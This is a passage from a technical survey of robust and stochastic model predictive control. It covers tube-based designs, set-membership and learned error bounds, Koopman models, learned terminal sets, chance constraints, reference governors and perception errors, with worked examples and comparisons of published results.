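The function w̃ bounds the model error at every state within distance s(k) of the planned state. Further conditions cap s and w, and the terminal set restricts the final state and the final tube size together. The optimisation has one more state, s, and one more input, w, than ordinary MPC.

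Because w̃ depends on the plan, the tube can shrink where the model error shrinks. A constant disturbance bound does not allow this. With a growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3 and no gusts, the linear robot has a model error of at most 0.1|x|. This gives w̃ = 0.1(|z| + s), so the tube follows s⁺ = 0.5s + 0.1(|z| + s) = 0.6s + 0.1|z|. If the plan halves the lean at each step, the tube changes as follows.

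| Step | Planned lean | Tube with a constant bound of 0.1 | Tube with w̃ = 0.1(\|z\| + s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.194 | 0.037 |

The proof of recursive feasibility follows the one for growing margins in linear systems, with inequalities in place of exact differences. After k steps, the candidate is at most ρᵏw(0) away from the old plan, with distance measured as √V. Its tube is smaller than the old one by at least the same amount:

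s_new(k) ≤ s_old(k+1) − ρᵏw(0).

The new tube therefore lies inside the old one, which satisfied every constraint. This inequality requires w̃ to be consistent, meaning that if one neighbourhood lies inside another, the smaller neighbourhood's error bound is no larger. Köhler and colleagues show how to construct such functions, for instance from a Lipschitz constant of the error bound. The theorem then gives robust constraint satisfaction and convergence to a region around the target.

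The cap on w also keeps the planner out of regions where the model error could exceed the cap, even when no limit is nearby.

### The quadrotor example

Köhler and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten states and three inputs, which must fly to a point one metre from a wall without tilting more than 45 degrees. Under bounded disturbances, ρ is 0.944 per 0.3-second step, and each step adds at most 0.048 to the tube size. (The paper prints 0.48, but its formula gives 0.048.) After ten steps the tube size is 0.37, on a scale where a tube of size 1 around the target just fits inside the limits.

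With a constant disturbance bound, the designer can calculate all the margins in advance, so the online computation is the same as for ordinary MPC. An earlier method, which optimises the shape of the tube online, needs 55 additional states and 30 additional inputs for the same quadrotor and takes about 500 times as long as the ordinary controller. The Lipschitz method needs little computation, but with a Lipschitz constant of L = 1.8, its tube exceeds the limits at the third step, and a ten-step horizon would work only if the disturbances were 99% smaller.

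In a second test, two parameters of the tilt dynamics were uncertain by ±10% and could vary over time. The planner now needed 15 steps, and its manoeuvres were gentler, with peak tilts and tilt commands 30 to 70% lower than in the first test. A constant bound would have required cutting either the permitted tilts and commands or the parameter uncertainty by 85%. Letting the bound vary made the computation take about 4.5 times as long as ordinary MPC. A simpler formula for w̃ cut that time by 32% but made the controller more cautious.

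These results all come from simulation, and the implementation departs from the theorem in two ways. It checks the limits only at the sampling instants, and its tube formula treats the state and input as constant during each 0.3-second interval, which the paper calls an approximation.

### Discarding parameters that contradict the data

So far the designer has supplied the uncertainty set. *Set-membership estimation* lets the controller shrink it during operation. Suppose the linear robot's growth factor a is constant but unknown, between 1.1 and 1.3, and each gust w is between −0.1 and 0.1. At a lean of 0.8 the controller applies −0.5 and then measures a lean of 0.56. Since 0.8a − 0.5 + w = 0.56, a must lie between 1.2 and 1.45. Combined with the original range, this leaves 1.2 to 1.3.

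After each measurement, the controller keeps only the parameter values in its current set that fit the new data. The set therefore never grows, and the true value always stays inside it. This guarantee is deterministic, provided that the true value was in the initial set, it does not change, and no disturbance exceeds its bound.

How fast the set shrinks depends on how far the robot leans. A measurement at a lean of x leaves a range of width 0.2/|x|, which is 0.25 at a lean of 0.8 but 2 at a lean of 0.1. So if a controller keeps the robot close to upright, the measurements barely narrow the set.

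*A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (Köhler, Kötting and colleagues, 2019) adds this kind of estimation to the scalar tube. A smaller parameter set never enlarges the predicted tube, so the old plan remains valid after every update and recursive feasibility is preserved. The exact intersection would gain more and more faces with each update, so the method encloses it in a box that never grows. The controller respects the limits for every parameter value still in the set, but optimises performance using a separate best estimate of the parameters in the cost function.

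*Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) also adapts the tube's shape, for linear systems. The controller uses a current estimate of A and B and treats the remaining model error as part of the disturbance. Whenever the parameter set shrinks, it recomputes the feedback gain, the shape of the cross-section and the terminal set. If the optimisation has no solution after an update, the controller returns to the previous estimate and gain, for which the theorem guarantees a solution.

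Dey and Bhasin present the method as avoiding the common assumption that one linear gain stabilises every model in the initial set with the same quadratic Lyapunov function, but it relaxes that assumption less than this suggests. Their first terminal set must remain invariant with the entire initial model error treated as a disturbance, and any gain that achieves this keeps the terminal set invariant for every model in the initial set. For a robot whose growth factor could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 3, no single gain stabilises every model, and the new method has no solution either. With the middle estimate of 1.75, the model error at full lean is 1.25, which is more than a terminal set within the limits can tolerate.

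The adaptation helped in a simulated system with two states and three uncertain matrix entries. The parameter set had shrunk visibly after one, three and eleven steps. The tube was smaller than that of a fixed homothetic design, the state approached the target faster, and the total cost was lower. These results come from one run of a small example, and the paper plots the gains without giving percentages.

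### Bounds that hold with some probability

Set-membership estimation needs a model whose form is known and only a few parameters are unknown. When the form is also unknown, designers fit a flexible model and estimate its error, and the resulting error bound usually holds only with some probability.

A *Gaussian process* predicts an unknown function from nearby data and returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and large far from it. Under suitable assumptions, the true function satisfies

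|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x in the region at once,

with a probability that the designer can choose through β. Such a bound would suit the scalar tube well, because the planner would keep away from states it has no data on. The assumption behind it is that f is smooth in the sense of the chosen covariance function, with a known bound on a certain norm of f. Nobody can measure that norm for a real robot, so β is partly a guess. In 2019 Köhler and colleagues described the robust MPC theory for such models as "rather immature" compared with set-membership methods, although they perform well in some experiments.

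Neural networks do not come with an error estimate. *Quantile regression* can provide one by training the network to output a level that the true value should stay below, say, 95% of the time. During training, an underestimate is penalized 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. In *Uncertainty-Aware Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025) train a network that predicts the whole horizon in one pass. Their controller, applied to a form of metal 3D printing, uses the predicted median to follow its reference and the outer quantiles to respect the limits. The stated aim is to satisfy the constraints more often. The method does not guarantee that they are always satisfied, because training does not ensure that the learned quantiles are correct on new data.

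*Conformal prediction* adds an error bound that is proven to hold with a chosen probability. The designer sets aside some data, computes the model's errors on it, and uses one of the largest as the bound. With 99 such errors, the 95th smallest covers the next error with a probability of at least 95%. The proof assumes that the next data point comes from the same source as the data set aside, so that any order of the 100 points is equally likely. A predictive controller can violate this assumption because it picks the inputs that look best according to the model, including some for which the model predicts a better result than the system will achieve. Also, a 95% bound at each step guarantees nothing for 20 steps together, because 20 risks of 5% can add up to 100%. A designer can avoid this problem by calibrating on the largest error along each whole trajectory.

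### Koopman models with contraction tubes

Two 2026 papers by the same two researchers show how much the kind of probability matters. Both use a *Koopman model*, which describes a nonlinear system with a longer list of variables, such as x₁, x₂, x₁² and x₁x₂, whose joint evolution is closer to linear. These models are bilinear, meaning they also contain products of these variables with the inputs. Their matrices are fitted to data by least squares.

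When such a model predicts several steps ahead, its entries can stop matching any real state. After one step, for example, the entry for x₁ may be 0.5 and the entry for x₁² may be 0.3, although 0.5² is 0.25. Any error bound measured on real states then no longer applies. Higuchi and Sato (2026), in *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, recompute the additional entries from the predicted state after each step. They then construct a tube with a contraction metric.

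The controller was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum, with 10,000 samples to fit the model and another 10,000 to validate its error set. The controller used nearly the maximum input from the start and reached the target faster than an earlier tube controller based on a linear Koopman model. The theorem guarantees only that the state ends up within 0.54 of the target, when the permitted angle is 1 radian, but in the simulation the distance was about 0.0000001 after 150 steps.

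The theorem also relies on an error set that contains every model error, but the validation shows only, with 90% confidence, that the set contains at least 90% of one-step errors for states drawn at random. If the set missed 10% of the errors, independently at each step, the chance of 150 steps without a miss would be about one in seven million. Higuchi and Sato acknowledge that the bound is only probabilistic and concerns the validation data, not the path of the controlled system.

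Their follow-up paper replaces this bound. Higuchi and Sato (2026), in *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds*, use a result of the form

model error ≤ c₁ × (size of the lifted state) + c₂ × (size of the input),

with both sizes measured from the target. The bound vanishes at the target, so they can prove that the state converges to the target itself and not just to its neighbourhood. There is still a probability, but it now refers to the draw of the training data. If the draw was good, the bound holds for all permitted states and inputs at once, and the risk does not build up from step to step. The price is a further assumption, that the chosen list of variables can represent the system with an error of the same proportional form. The tests are again numerical, and one of them has a wheeled robot that has to avoid obstacles.

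Some learned models recover the system's equations. Razani (2026), in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems*, fits a short formula to 1,500 samples from a simulated chaotic system with four states and recovers all eleven coefficients with errors below 0.0001. The state stayed inside the tube built on this model for all 20,000 controlled steps. The conditions were ideal, since the samples had no noise, the derivatives were exact, and the true coefficients were known for comparison. The calculated worst-case input exceeded the actuator limit, so Razani could not prove that the input would always stay within the limit and instead checked this in simulation, where the input peaked at 70% of the limit.

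### Learned terminal sets

Nonlinear systems also lack a ready-made terminal set. For a robot arm, requiring every plan to end at a standstill is safe, but it makes the arm slow when the horizon is short. The set of all states from which the arm can still brake in time is larger, but nobody can calculate it exactly for an arm with several joints.

Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, train a neural network to estimate the highest speed from which a robot arm can stop within 45 steps without a collision, given its joint angles and direction of motion. Generating the 600,000 training examples, each by solving an optimisation problem, took about ten hours on a 32-core machine. The controller reduces the network's estimate by a safety margin.

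A learned set S is generally not invariant, even if the arm can stop safely from every state in it. While stopping, the arm may pass through states outside S because the network underestimates its ability to stop safely from them. The usual proof then fails. Lunardi and colleagues therefore require a moving point of the plan to lie in S. If the state 45 steps ahead lies in S, the plan made one control step later must be in S 44 steps ahead. A penalty pushes the end of the plan back into S, and once it gets there, the requirement moves back to the end. The optimisation stays feasible if, for some K no larger than the horizon, the arm can always get from S back to S in exactly K steps. Ordinary invariance is the special case K = 1.

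They concede that no one can guarantee this property for a learned set either. If the required point comes too close to the present, the controller aborts the task and follows a braking trajectory from a state in S. The safety proof assumes that the arm can stop from every state in S, that the computer finds the trajectory in time, and that there are no disturbances or model errors.

In simulation, an arm with four moving joints had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground from 400 random starting positions. Without a terminal set, almost 70% of the runs failed at a horizon of 15 steps. With the moving requirement, a horizon of 45 steps and a safety margin above 30%, fewer than 2% of runs failed, and the tracking cost was 15 to 18% above the optimum. No runs failed with the standstill requirement, but its tracking cost was over 30% above the optimum. The learned set therefore made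 the arm faster, but a few runs still violated limits that the theorem guarantees, so at least one of its assumptions was false in those runs. One reason may be that the controller tolerates small violations of the network's limit, because strict enforcement led to many unnecessary aborts. Lunardi and colleagues also ran the method on a real six-joint arm, the only hardware result among these studies of learned models and sets.

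### Old data and new conditions

A bound fitted to past data may become wrong if the robot enters states that the data did not cover or if the robot itself changes.

The first problem has fairly good answers. Higuchi and Sato draw their samples from the whole permitted region, and their second bound holds throughout it, whichever path the controller takes. Sampling the whole region is practical for a pendulum with two states. For a robot with dozens of states, no data set covers the region densely, so the designer has to rely on smoothness assumptions or keep the robot near the data.

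None of the answers fully solves the second problem. Set-membership estimation is particularly vulnerable because its sets never grow again. Suppose the robot's true growth factor is 1.25 and a single gust of 0.13 exceeds the assumed bound of 0.1. At a lean of 0.8, the next measurement can reduce the set to values between 1.2875 and 1.3, which excludes the true value. The controller then plans with a thin tube around the wrong model. The backup in Dey and Bhasin's method may not help, because it acts only when the optimisation has no solution, and a solution may well exist here. A worn motor or a new payload has the same effect.

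The designer can instead let the parameters vary within fixed bounds, as in the second quadrotor test, and give up the benefit of learning. A compromise is to enlarge the parameter set before each measurement by as much as the parameters can drift in one step. This keeps the guarantee for slow changes but requires a bound on the drift, which is another assumption that the designer cannot prove from the data.

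Data can show that a bound is false. If the measured state lies outside the set predicted for it one step earlier, at least one assumption has failed. This check takes almost no computation, but it detects an error only after it has happened, and it misses errors that stay inside an overly wide predicted set.

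## Worst-case, probabilistic and ordinary predictive control compared

Ordinary MPC ignores disturbances in its predictions but still reacts to them, because it replans at every step. A design that plans for disturbances must therefore improve on ordinary MPC by enough to justify its extra complexity. In 1999 Bemporad and Morari thought that no robust method did so in industry. In 2015 David Mayne, one of the inventors of tube MPC, argued that much of the later research had not solved the problem either.

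### Mayne's critique

One of Mayne's objections concerns the people who run the controller. A carmaker can pay experts to develop one controller and use it widely, but process plants are all different, and the staff who maintain their controllers are usually not control experts. These staff need to see the plant's predicted behaviour. Open-loop predictions are of little use because they greatly overstate the spread of possible outcomes.

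Another objection is the size of the optimisation. Mayne considers a modest plant with 150 states, 50 inputs and 50 limited outputs. A method that checks each plan against several thousand random disturbance sequences must satisfy about 100,000 constraints. For nonlinear systems, planning a separate feedback law for each future step looks harder than designing a single control law offline, and MPC was supposed to avoid that offline design.

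Mayne proposes to move most of the work offline:

1. Compute a central trajectory to the target once, with the nominal model and tightened limits, for example half the original ones.
2. At every step, use ordinary MPC to steer the real system back towards this trajectory. This optimisation has input limits but no state limits and no terminal set.
3. Before operation, search for a tightening that keeps the real system within its original limits for every disturbance, or for all but a stated share of random ones.

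The third step is still a hard problem, but it has few unknowns and does not have to be solved in real time. Mayne presents the scheme only as evidence that simpler online strategies exist. It is better suited to a plant that moves between known operating points than to a mobile robot, whose central trajectory may become useless when an obstacle moves.

### The robustness that ordinary MPC already has

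*Inherent robustness* is the tolerance of small disturbances that ordinary MPC has without any provision for them. In the balancing robot, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, it comes from the terminal controller, which moves the state well inside the terminal set. Suppose the motor limit |u| ≤ 1 is hard, the lean limit is soft, and each ten-step plan must end in |z| ≤ 1, where the terminal controller is −0.7z. After one step without a gust, the shifted plan ends within 0.5 of upright, because the terminal controller halves the lean. A gust w during that step moves the end of the shifted plan by 1.2¹⁰w, or about 6.2w, so the plan still ends in the terminal set if the gust is no larger than 0.5/6.2 ≈ 0.08.

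Rawlings and McAllister, in *Harmonizing the use of optimization and feedback in process operations and control*, state the general conditions:

- The model and the costs are continuous.
- The inputs are bounded, and all state limits within the horizon are soft.
- The terminal controller meets the usual condition for nominal stability, and the terminal set contains all states whose terminal cost is below some level.
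- The stage cost grows with the distance from the target.

Under these conditions, for any region of starting states with bounded optimal cost, there is some δ > 0 such that disturbances up to δ cause neither infeasibility nor instability. The theorem does not establish how large δ is. It also gives no guarantee for the soft limits, so it cannot replace robust constraint satisfaction.

In *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright prove robustness to small disturbances and state estimation errors for a controller whose solver may miss the global optimum. If state limits are hard, the proof also needs a continuity assumption.

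### When arbitrarily small disturbances are enough

Continuity matters because a closed loop with a discontinuous control law can have no tolerance to disturbances. Consider a closed loop with two states, x₁ and x₂, whose distance from the target is r. If x₁ is not zero, the next state is (0, r). If x₁ is zero, the next state is (0, 0), which is the target. Every state therefore reaches the target within two steps. But if a disturbance adds one millionth to x₁ at every step, then after the first step x₁ is never zero and the distance never shrinks.

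*Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grim, Messina and colleagues, 2003) presents nonlinear MPC controllers with the same defect as this rule, which does not itself come from an optimisation. Arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state far from the target, even though the optimisation has a solution at every step. This can happen with state limits, or with a terminal constraint and a short horizon. It requires both the optimal cost and the control law to be discontinuous somewhere inside the feasible region, which does not occur for linear systems with convex limits. The journal version appeared in 2004, and Rawlings (2025) credits its examples with motivating the study of inherent robustness.

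Obstacles cause such jumps in practice. A vehicle approaching a post head-on might plan to pass on whichever side looks nearer. If it moves sideways at 1 metre per second and replans every 0.1 seconds, a sensor error of just over 5 centimetres can make it swing between 5 centimetres left and 5 centimetres right of the centre line until it reaches the post. If it replans every 0.01 seconds, an error of about half a centimetre is enough. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues observe in *Hybrid MPC* that in obstacle avoidance with sampled feedback, the noise that the controller can tolerate necessarily shrinks to zero as the sampling period does. They propose changes to MPC that make it more robust to such noise.

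A jump does not always do harm. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, study the system

x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³,

in which each plan must reach (0, 0) in three steps. From (3, 3), three inputs of −1 do this at the lowest cost. From (3, 2.99), no plan near that one works, and the first input must be below −3 or close to 5 or more. The optimal cost therefore jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9. But after one step the state must be able to reach the target in two more, and the states that can do so lie away from the curve. Only near the target does the gap become small, and there the jump in cost is small too. Allan and Rawlings prove that the controller is robust.

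### How much performance is at stake

At a 1988 workshop, Shell's research team tried min-max MPC on the company's standard control problem. According to Rawlings and McAllister, it was no more robust than ordinary MPC, because its predictions were open-loop.

The gain over ordinary MPC from accounting for uncertainty can be small, even with the best possible feedback. Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, compare ordinary MPC with the policy that has the lowest average cost. They prove that, for a smooth problem without constraints, the two inputs differ by an amount proportional to σ² when σ, the standard deviation of the disturbances, is small. Near an optimum, the extra cost grows with the square of the input error, and so with σ⁴. Halving σ therefore divides the extra cost by sixteen.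 The extra cost is zero for a linear system with a quadratic cost, no constraints and independent disturbances.

Messerer and colleagues tested this on a small unstable nonlinear system by calculating every branch of a ten-step disturbance tree. At σ = 0.05 the two controllers' costs were almost indistinguishable. From about σ = 0.1 the fourth-power relation failed for the larger starting states. The system had a soft limit 0.1 below the target, so a single disturbance at that noise level was as large as the gap. They conclude that planning for uncertainty can bring significant gains only if disturbances are large or there are constraints. A vehicle beside a kerb or a robot near its maximum lean always faces constraints.

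### Chance constraints

*Stochastic MPC* describes disturbances by a probability distribution instead of a set. It usually minimises the average cost, and it replaces hard state limits with chance constraints:

Pr(c·x ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε.

The state x is the planned state z plus the error e, so the constraint holds if c·z ≤ d − q, where c·e exceeds q with a probability of at most ε. *Robust and Stochastic MPC; what is the correct formulation?* (Mayne, 2019) shows that worst-case design has the same form, except that q must cover every possible error. If the system is linear and the gain is fixed, the designer can calculate q in advance, as in tube MPC.

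Suppose the robot's gusts are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a feedback gain of −0.7, the error's standard deviation settles at 0.05/√0.75 ≈ 0.058. The margin from the upper lean limit depends on what the designer requires.

| Requirement | Margin | Highest planned lean |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% risk at each step | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| At most 1% risk at each step | 0.134 | 0.866 |
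| At most 5% risk over 20 steps together, split equally | 0.162 | 0.838 |
| At most 5% risk at each step, if only the mean and variance of the error are known | 0.252 | 0.748 |
| No violation for any gust up to 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

The third row is a *joint* chance constraint. Mesbah (2016), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, reports that dividing the total risk unevenly between steps and limits can improve performance, because the optimiser can allow more risk where it helps most.

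The fourth row is a simple *distributionally robust* design, which guards against every distribution in a set. It needs a larger margin than the worst-case design here because it ignores the maximum gust size. Designers can also define the set as all distributions within some distance of the recorded data. They usually use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For example, the distance between "always zero" and "0.1 to the left or right with equal chance" is 0.1.

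Even without such a design, stochastic MPC tolerates small errors in the assumed distribution. Rawlings and McAllister bound the average distance from the target, and their bound grows gradually with the Wasserstein distance between the assumed and true distributions. They note that this also holds for ordinary MPC, which is stochastic MPC with an assumed disturbance of zero.

Stochastic MPC can also behave in ways an operator would not expect. Rawlings and McAllister simulate two tanks in which the first drains into the second at an uncertain rate. With x₁ as the first tank's level relative to its target, the flow into the second is x₁ + w(1 + x₁), where w is −0.3, 0 or 0.3. The cost weights errors in the second tank 200 times as heavily as errors in the first. Even if no disturbance ever occurs and both tanks start at their targets, the controller lowers x₁ to about −0.6 and keeps it there.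 This reduces the largest disturbance to the second tank from 0.3 to 0.12, which lowers the average cost. That is the right decision if the cost represents money, but ordinary MPC does better if the task is to hold both levels.

### Unbounded disturbances and recursive feasibility

A normal distribution sets no upper limit on gusts, which undermines recursive feasibility. If the robot plans from its measured lean with a 5% risk per step, the next planned lean can be at most 0.918. Full motor power can achieve this only from leans of up to 1.6. Eventually a gust will push the robot past 1.6, and the optimisation will have no solution. With these numbers, that would take a gust of more than 13 standard deviations, so the problem seems purely theoretical if gusts are normally distributed that far from the mean. They may not be, and nobody has data on events so rare.

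Most proofs avoid the difficulty by assuming bounded disturbances. Some methods then add a constraint on the first step of the plan, which restores recursive feasibility but, as Mayne notes, takes a lot of computation. Mayne prefers the simplest tube rule, which continues each plan from the previous one regardless of the gusts, so it cannot run out of solutions. With unbounded gusts, however, the feedback correction Ke is also unbounded and will at some point exceed what the motor can deliver.

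Mesbah describes methods that enforce hard input limits by clipping each measured disturbance before the controller reacts to it. Some of them have proofs of recursive feasibility and of a bounded average squared state. They require a system that does not diverge on its own, which excludes the balancing robot. In 2015 Mayne concluded that stochastic MPC had no fully satisfactory terminal conditions.

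### Sampled scenarios against guaranteed designs

If the distribution is complicated, the designer can draw N random disturbance sequences and require the plan to respect the limits for all of them. Deori, Garatti and Prandini, in *Computational approaches to robust Model Predictive Control*, use a theorem that gives the necessary number. For a convex problem with r unknowns, the risk of violating any limit over the horizon is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

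N ≥ [r + 1 + ln(1/β) + √(2(r + 1) ln(1/β))] / ε.

With ten unknowns, ε = 5% and β = one in a million, this gives 845 scenarios. Reducing β to one in a billion raises the number to only 1,062, but reducing ε to 0.1% raises it to about 42,000. Mayne's modest plant has at least 500 unknowns at a horizon of ten, so even a 5% risk requires over 12,000 scenarios. Mayne's estimate of 100,000 constraints was therefore too low.

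Deori and colleagues compare this approach with two guaranteed designs, one using a rigid tube and the other using a tube that grows along the horizon and whose faces have fixed directions. They start each system at its target and reduce the limits on states and inputs until the optimisation has no solution. A smaller number means the method copes with tighter limits. The first system has two states, disturbances of up to 0.2 in each, and a ten-step horizon. The second has two masses and two springs, disturbances of up to 1, and a five-step horizon.

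| Method | Two-state system: state / input limit | Springs: deformation / input limit |
|---|---|---|
| Growing tube | 0.74 / 0.46 | 23 / 20 |
| Rigid tube | 0.53 / 0.35 | 5.2 / 4.2 |
| Scenarios, fixed gain | 0.44 / 0.30 | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| Scenarios, optimised feedback | 0.39 / 0.28 | 2.8 / 1.7 |

Deori and colleagues attribute the gap to sets that overestimate the true spread. This is clearly right for the growing tube, which uses a box as its cross-section on the springs, but not for the rigid tube on the two-state system. There, adding up the worst cases under the same feedback gain gives 0.52 for the state and 0.35 for the input, so the tube is almost exact. The scenario method accepts tighter limits on that system because its weaker requirement leaves out rare disturbance sequences.

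The choice of feedback matters about as much. A feedback law that removes each disturbance from the two-state system within two steps keeps both states within 0.40 for every disturbance, although it needs inputs of up to 0.40. The comparison did not include a guaranteed design with optimised feedback, such as the disturbance-affine method. When the limits were loose, all the methods performed similarly. Deori and colleagues concede that the question of recursive feasibility is still open for the scenario approach when there are state limits.

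### Reference governors

A *reference governor* leaves an existing controller in place and changes only the target it receives. At each step, it moves the current target υ towards the desired target r:

υ_new = υ + κ(r − υ), with κ between 0 and 1.

The governor chooses the largest κ for which holding υ_new constant from then on would keep the system within every limit, for all disturbances in W. Keeping the old target is always safe, so an allowed κ always exists. The governor needs no general optimisation, because it can compute κ with a short list of divisions.

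In the robot example, the controller is u = −0.7x + 0.5υ, the lean is −1, the current target is −0.8 and the desired target is 0.8. If the governor passed 0.8 to the controller at once, the input would have to be 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is more than the motor can deliver. The governor therefore passes 0.6. One step later, the lean is between −0.3 and −0.1, and the governor can pass 0.8.

*Can reference governors outperform tube-based predictive control?* (Sarbini, Rossiter and Trodden, 2023) compared a governor with rigid-tube MPC, which had a six-step horizon, on a cart whose target lay close to a position limit. The table shows average tracking costs for five settings of the main controller, and how far the governor's target stayed from the desired one.

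| Weight on input relative to state | Governor's cost | Tube MPC's cost | Distance from desired target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.27 |

The governor had the lower cost at three of the five settings. It could use the full input when the target changed, while the tube controller had to keep some in reserve for corrections. The tube controller's cost varied less between settings. Sarbini and colleagues argue for governors mainly as a simple way to handle output disturbances, but in this example disturbances affected only the state. The result shows that the simpler governor can outperform the tube controller on one small system, and that the governor's performance depends heavily on the controller it supervises.

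### Choosing between them

Ordinary MPC with soft limits is hard to beat when the task is to hold a target, disturbances are small, and crossing a limit costs money but does no lasting damage. These conditions are common in the process industry. In 1969 the control theorist Murray Wonham warned that stochastic designs bring only marginal improvements unless disturbances are very large, in which case "the system is useless anyway". Rawlings and McAllister think this pessimism is still justified for tracking but not for economic objectives, where an accurate model of the randomness can bring substantial savings. Stochastic MPC is therefore a good choice if the designer has plenty of data on the disturbances and can tolerate occasional violations. If a well-tuned controller already exists and approaches its limits mainly when the target changes, a reference governor is the easiest way to add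 a guarantee.

The case for worst-case design is strongest when a single violation is irreversible. At ten steps per second, a risk of 0.1% per step allows one violation every 100 seconds on average. Reducing this to one violation in 10,000 hours would require a risk of about three in a billion per step. For a plan with ten unknowns, the scenario formula then requires about 15 billion samples. An engineer may not know the probability of such rare disturbances but may still know the maximum thrust error of an engine or the steepest slope on a site.

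Real disturbances are also rarely independent from one step to the next. A crosswind or a worn motor pushes in the same direction for a long time. A steady push of 0.05, which is one standard deviation in the example above, makes the robot's error settle at 0.1. A plan that uses the 5% margin of 0.095 would break the limit at every step instead of one step in twenty. The worst-case tube for gusts up to 0.1 covers this push and needs hardly more online computation than ordinary MPC.

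A bound that covers every possibility can leave no usable plan, for example when a robot must allow for any movement by a person nearby. Worst-case design is the better choice if the designer can defend a bound tight enough to leave one.

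## Sensing errors, exceeded bounds and failed optimisations

The proof for tube MPC starts from a state at which the optimisation has a solution, and an engineer can check that before switching the robot on. After that, the proof needs the following at every step:

- The controller knows the current state.
- The disturbance, including any model error, lies in W.
- The computer finds a plan that meets all the constraints before the next input is due.
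- The limits do not change in a way that rules out the old plan.

Limits change mainly when people or vehicles move nearby. The other assumptions can fail even if the robot is alone in an empty hall.

### Planning with an estimated state

Most robots cannot measure their whole state. An observer estimates it by correcting the model's prediction with each new measurement, and *output-feedback MPC* plans from the estimate x̂. The tube feedback becomes

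u = v + K(x̂ − z).

*A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) splits the distance between the real state and the plan into two parts:

x − z = (x − x̂) + (x̂ − z).

The estimation error x − x̂ comes from the sensors and the observer, and the feedback acts to remove the control error x̂ − z. The tube has to contain the sum of the two errors.

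Suppose the balancing robot's tilt sensor is wrong by at most 0.05, and the controller uses the reading as its estimate. One way to build the tube is to compute a tube for the estimates and then add the set of possible estimation errors, as *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* does (Dey and Bhasin, 2025). If ê is the robot's current estimation error and ê⁺ the next one, the estimate follows the nominal model plus a disturbance of w + 1.2ê − ê⁺, which can reach 0.1 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.21. With K = −0.7, the estimates stay within 0.42 of the plan and the real lean within 0.47.

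The 2019 scheme bounds both errors together, which is less conservative here. The robot's total error e = x − z follows e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.7ê + w, so its magnitude never exceeds 0.135/0.5 = 0.27. The layered tube is wider because it includes the same reading error several times, each time with the worst-case sign. The planned lean can reach 0.73 with the joint bound but only 0.53 with the layered tube, compared with 0.8 for a perfect sensor.

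For nonlinear systems, *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) computes bounds on the estimation error during operation. A simplified version needs about as much computation as ordinary output-feedback MPC.

All these proofs assume bounds on the sensor error and the error in the initial estimate. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) applies set-membership estimation to the initial state as well as the model, but the initial sets must still contain the true values.

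### Why cameras rarely supply a hard bound

A tilt sensor's data sheet lists its largest error, but no such figure exists for a neural network that estimates position from camera images. Glare or an unfamiliar surface can cause an error of almost any size. Some designers therefore assume a bound. The lane-keeping controller in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026), for example, uses a predefined set of output errors. It also adapts its safety margins to the road curvature detected by the camera, so the margins may be wrong if the detected curvature is wrong.

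Camera errors often do not average to zero. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) drops the usual assumption of Gaussian noise and allows errors with a nonzero mean.

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bound on sensor error from data. The method compresses each image into a few numbers and fits a polynomial b(x) that should lie above the compression error at every state x. The controller treats b(x) as the worst-case sensor error and optimises its feedback with system level synthesis. Because b depends on the state, the planner can choose a route where the sensors work better. In a benchmark with light and dark regions, it steered through the region of low sensor error and ended with less uncertainty about its position.

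The guarantee depends on b being a true bound on the sensing error. The fitting procedure penalises data points above the curve but does not forbid them, so even some of the calibration errors may exceed the bound. In simulation, a car that used overhead camera images broke its limits in 12 of 750 runs, compared with 49 when the controller planned as if its observations were perfect. In those 12 runs, at least one premise of the theorem was false.

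### Statistical bounds on perception error

Conformal prediction is a natural alternative that computes the error bound from held-out calibration data. If one bound covers all situations, rare difficult images make the controller cautious everywhere. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that perception errors often depend more on the state than on time, so it lets the bound vary with the state. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) sorts the calibration data into categories with separate bounds. Its follower robots must keep the leader in view, and near the edge of the view even a moderate estimation error can make an unsafe state look safe.

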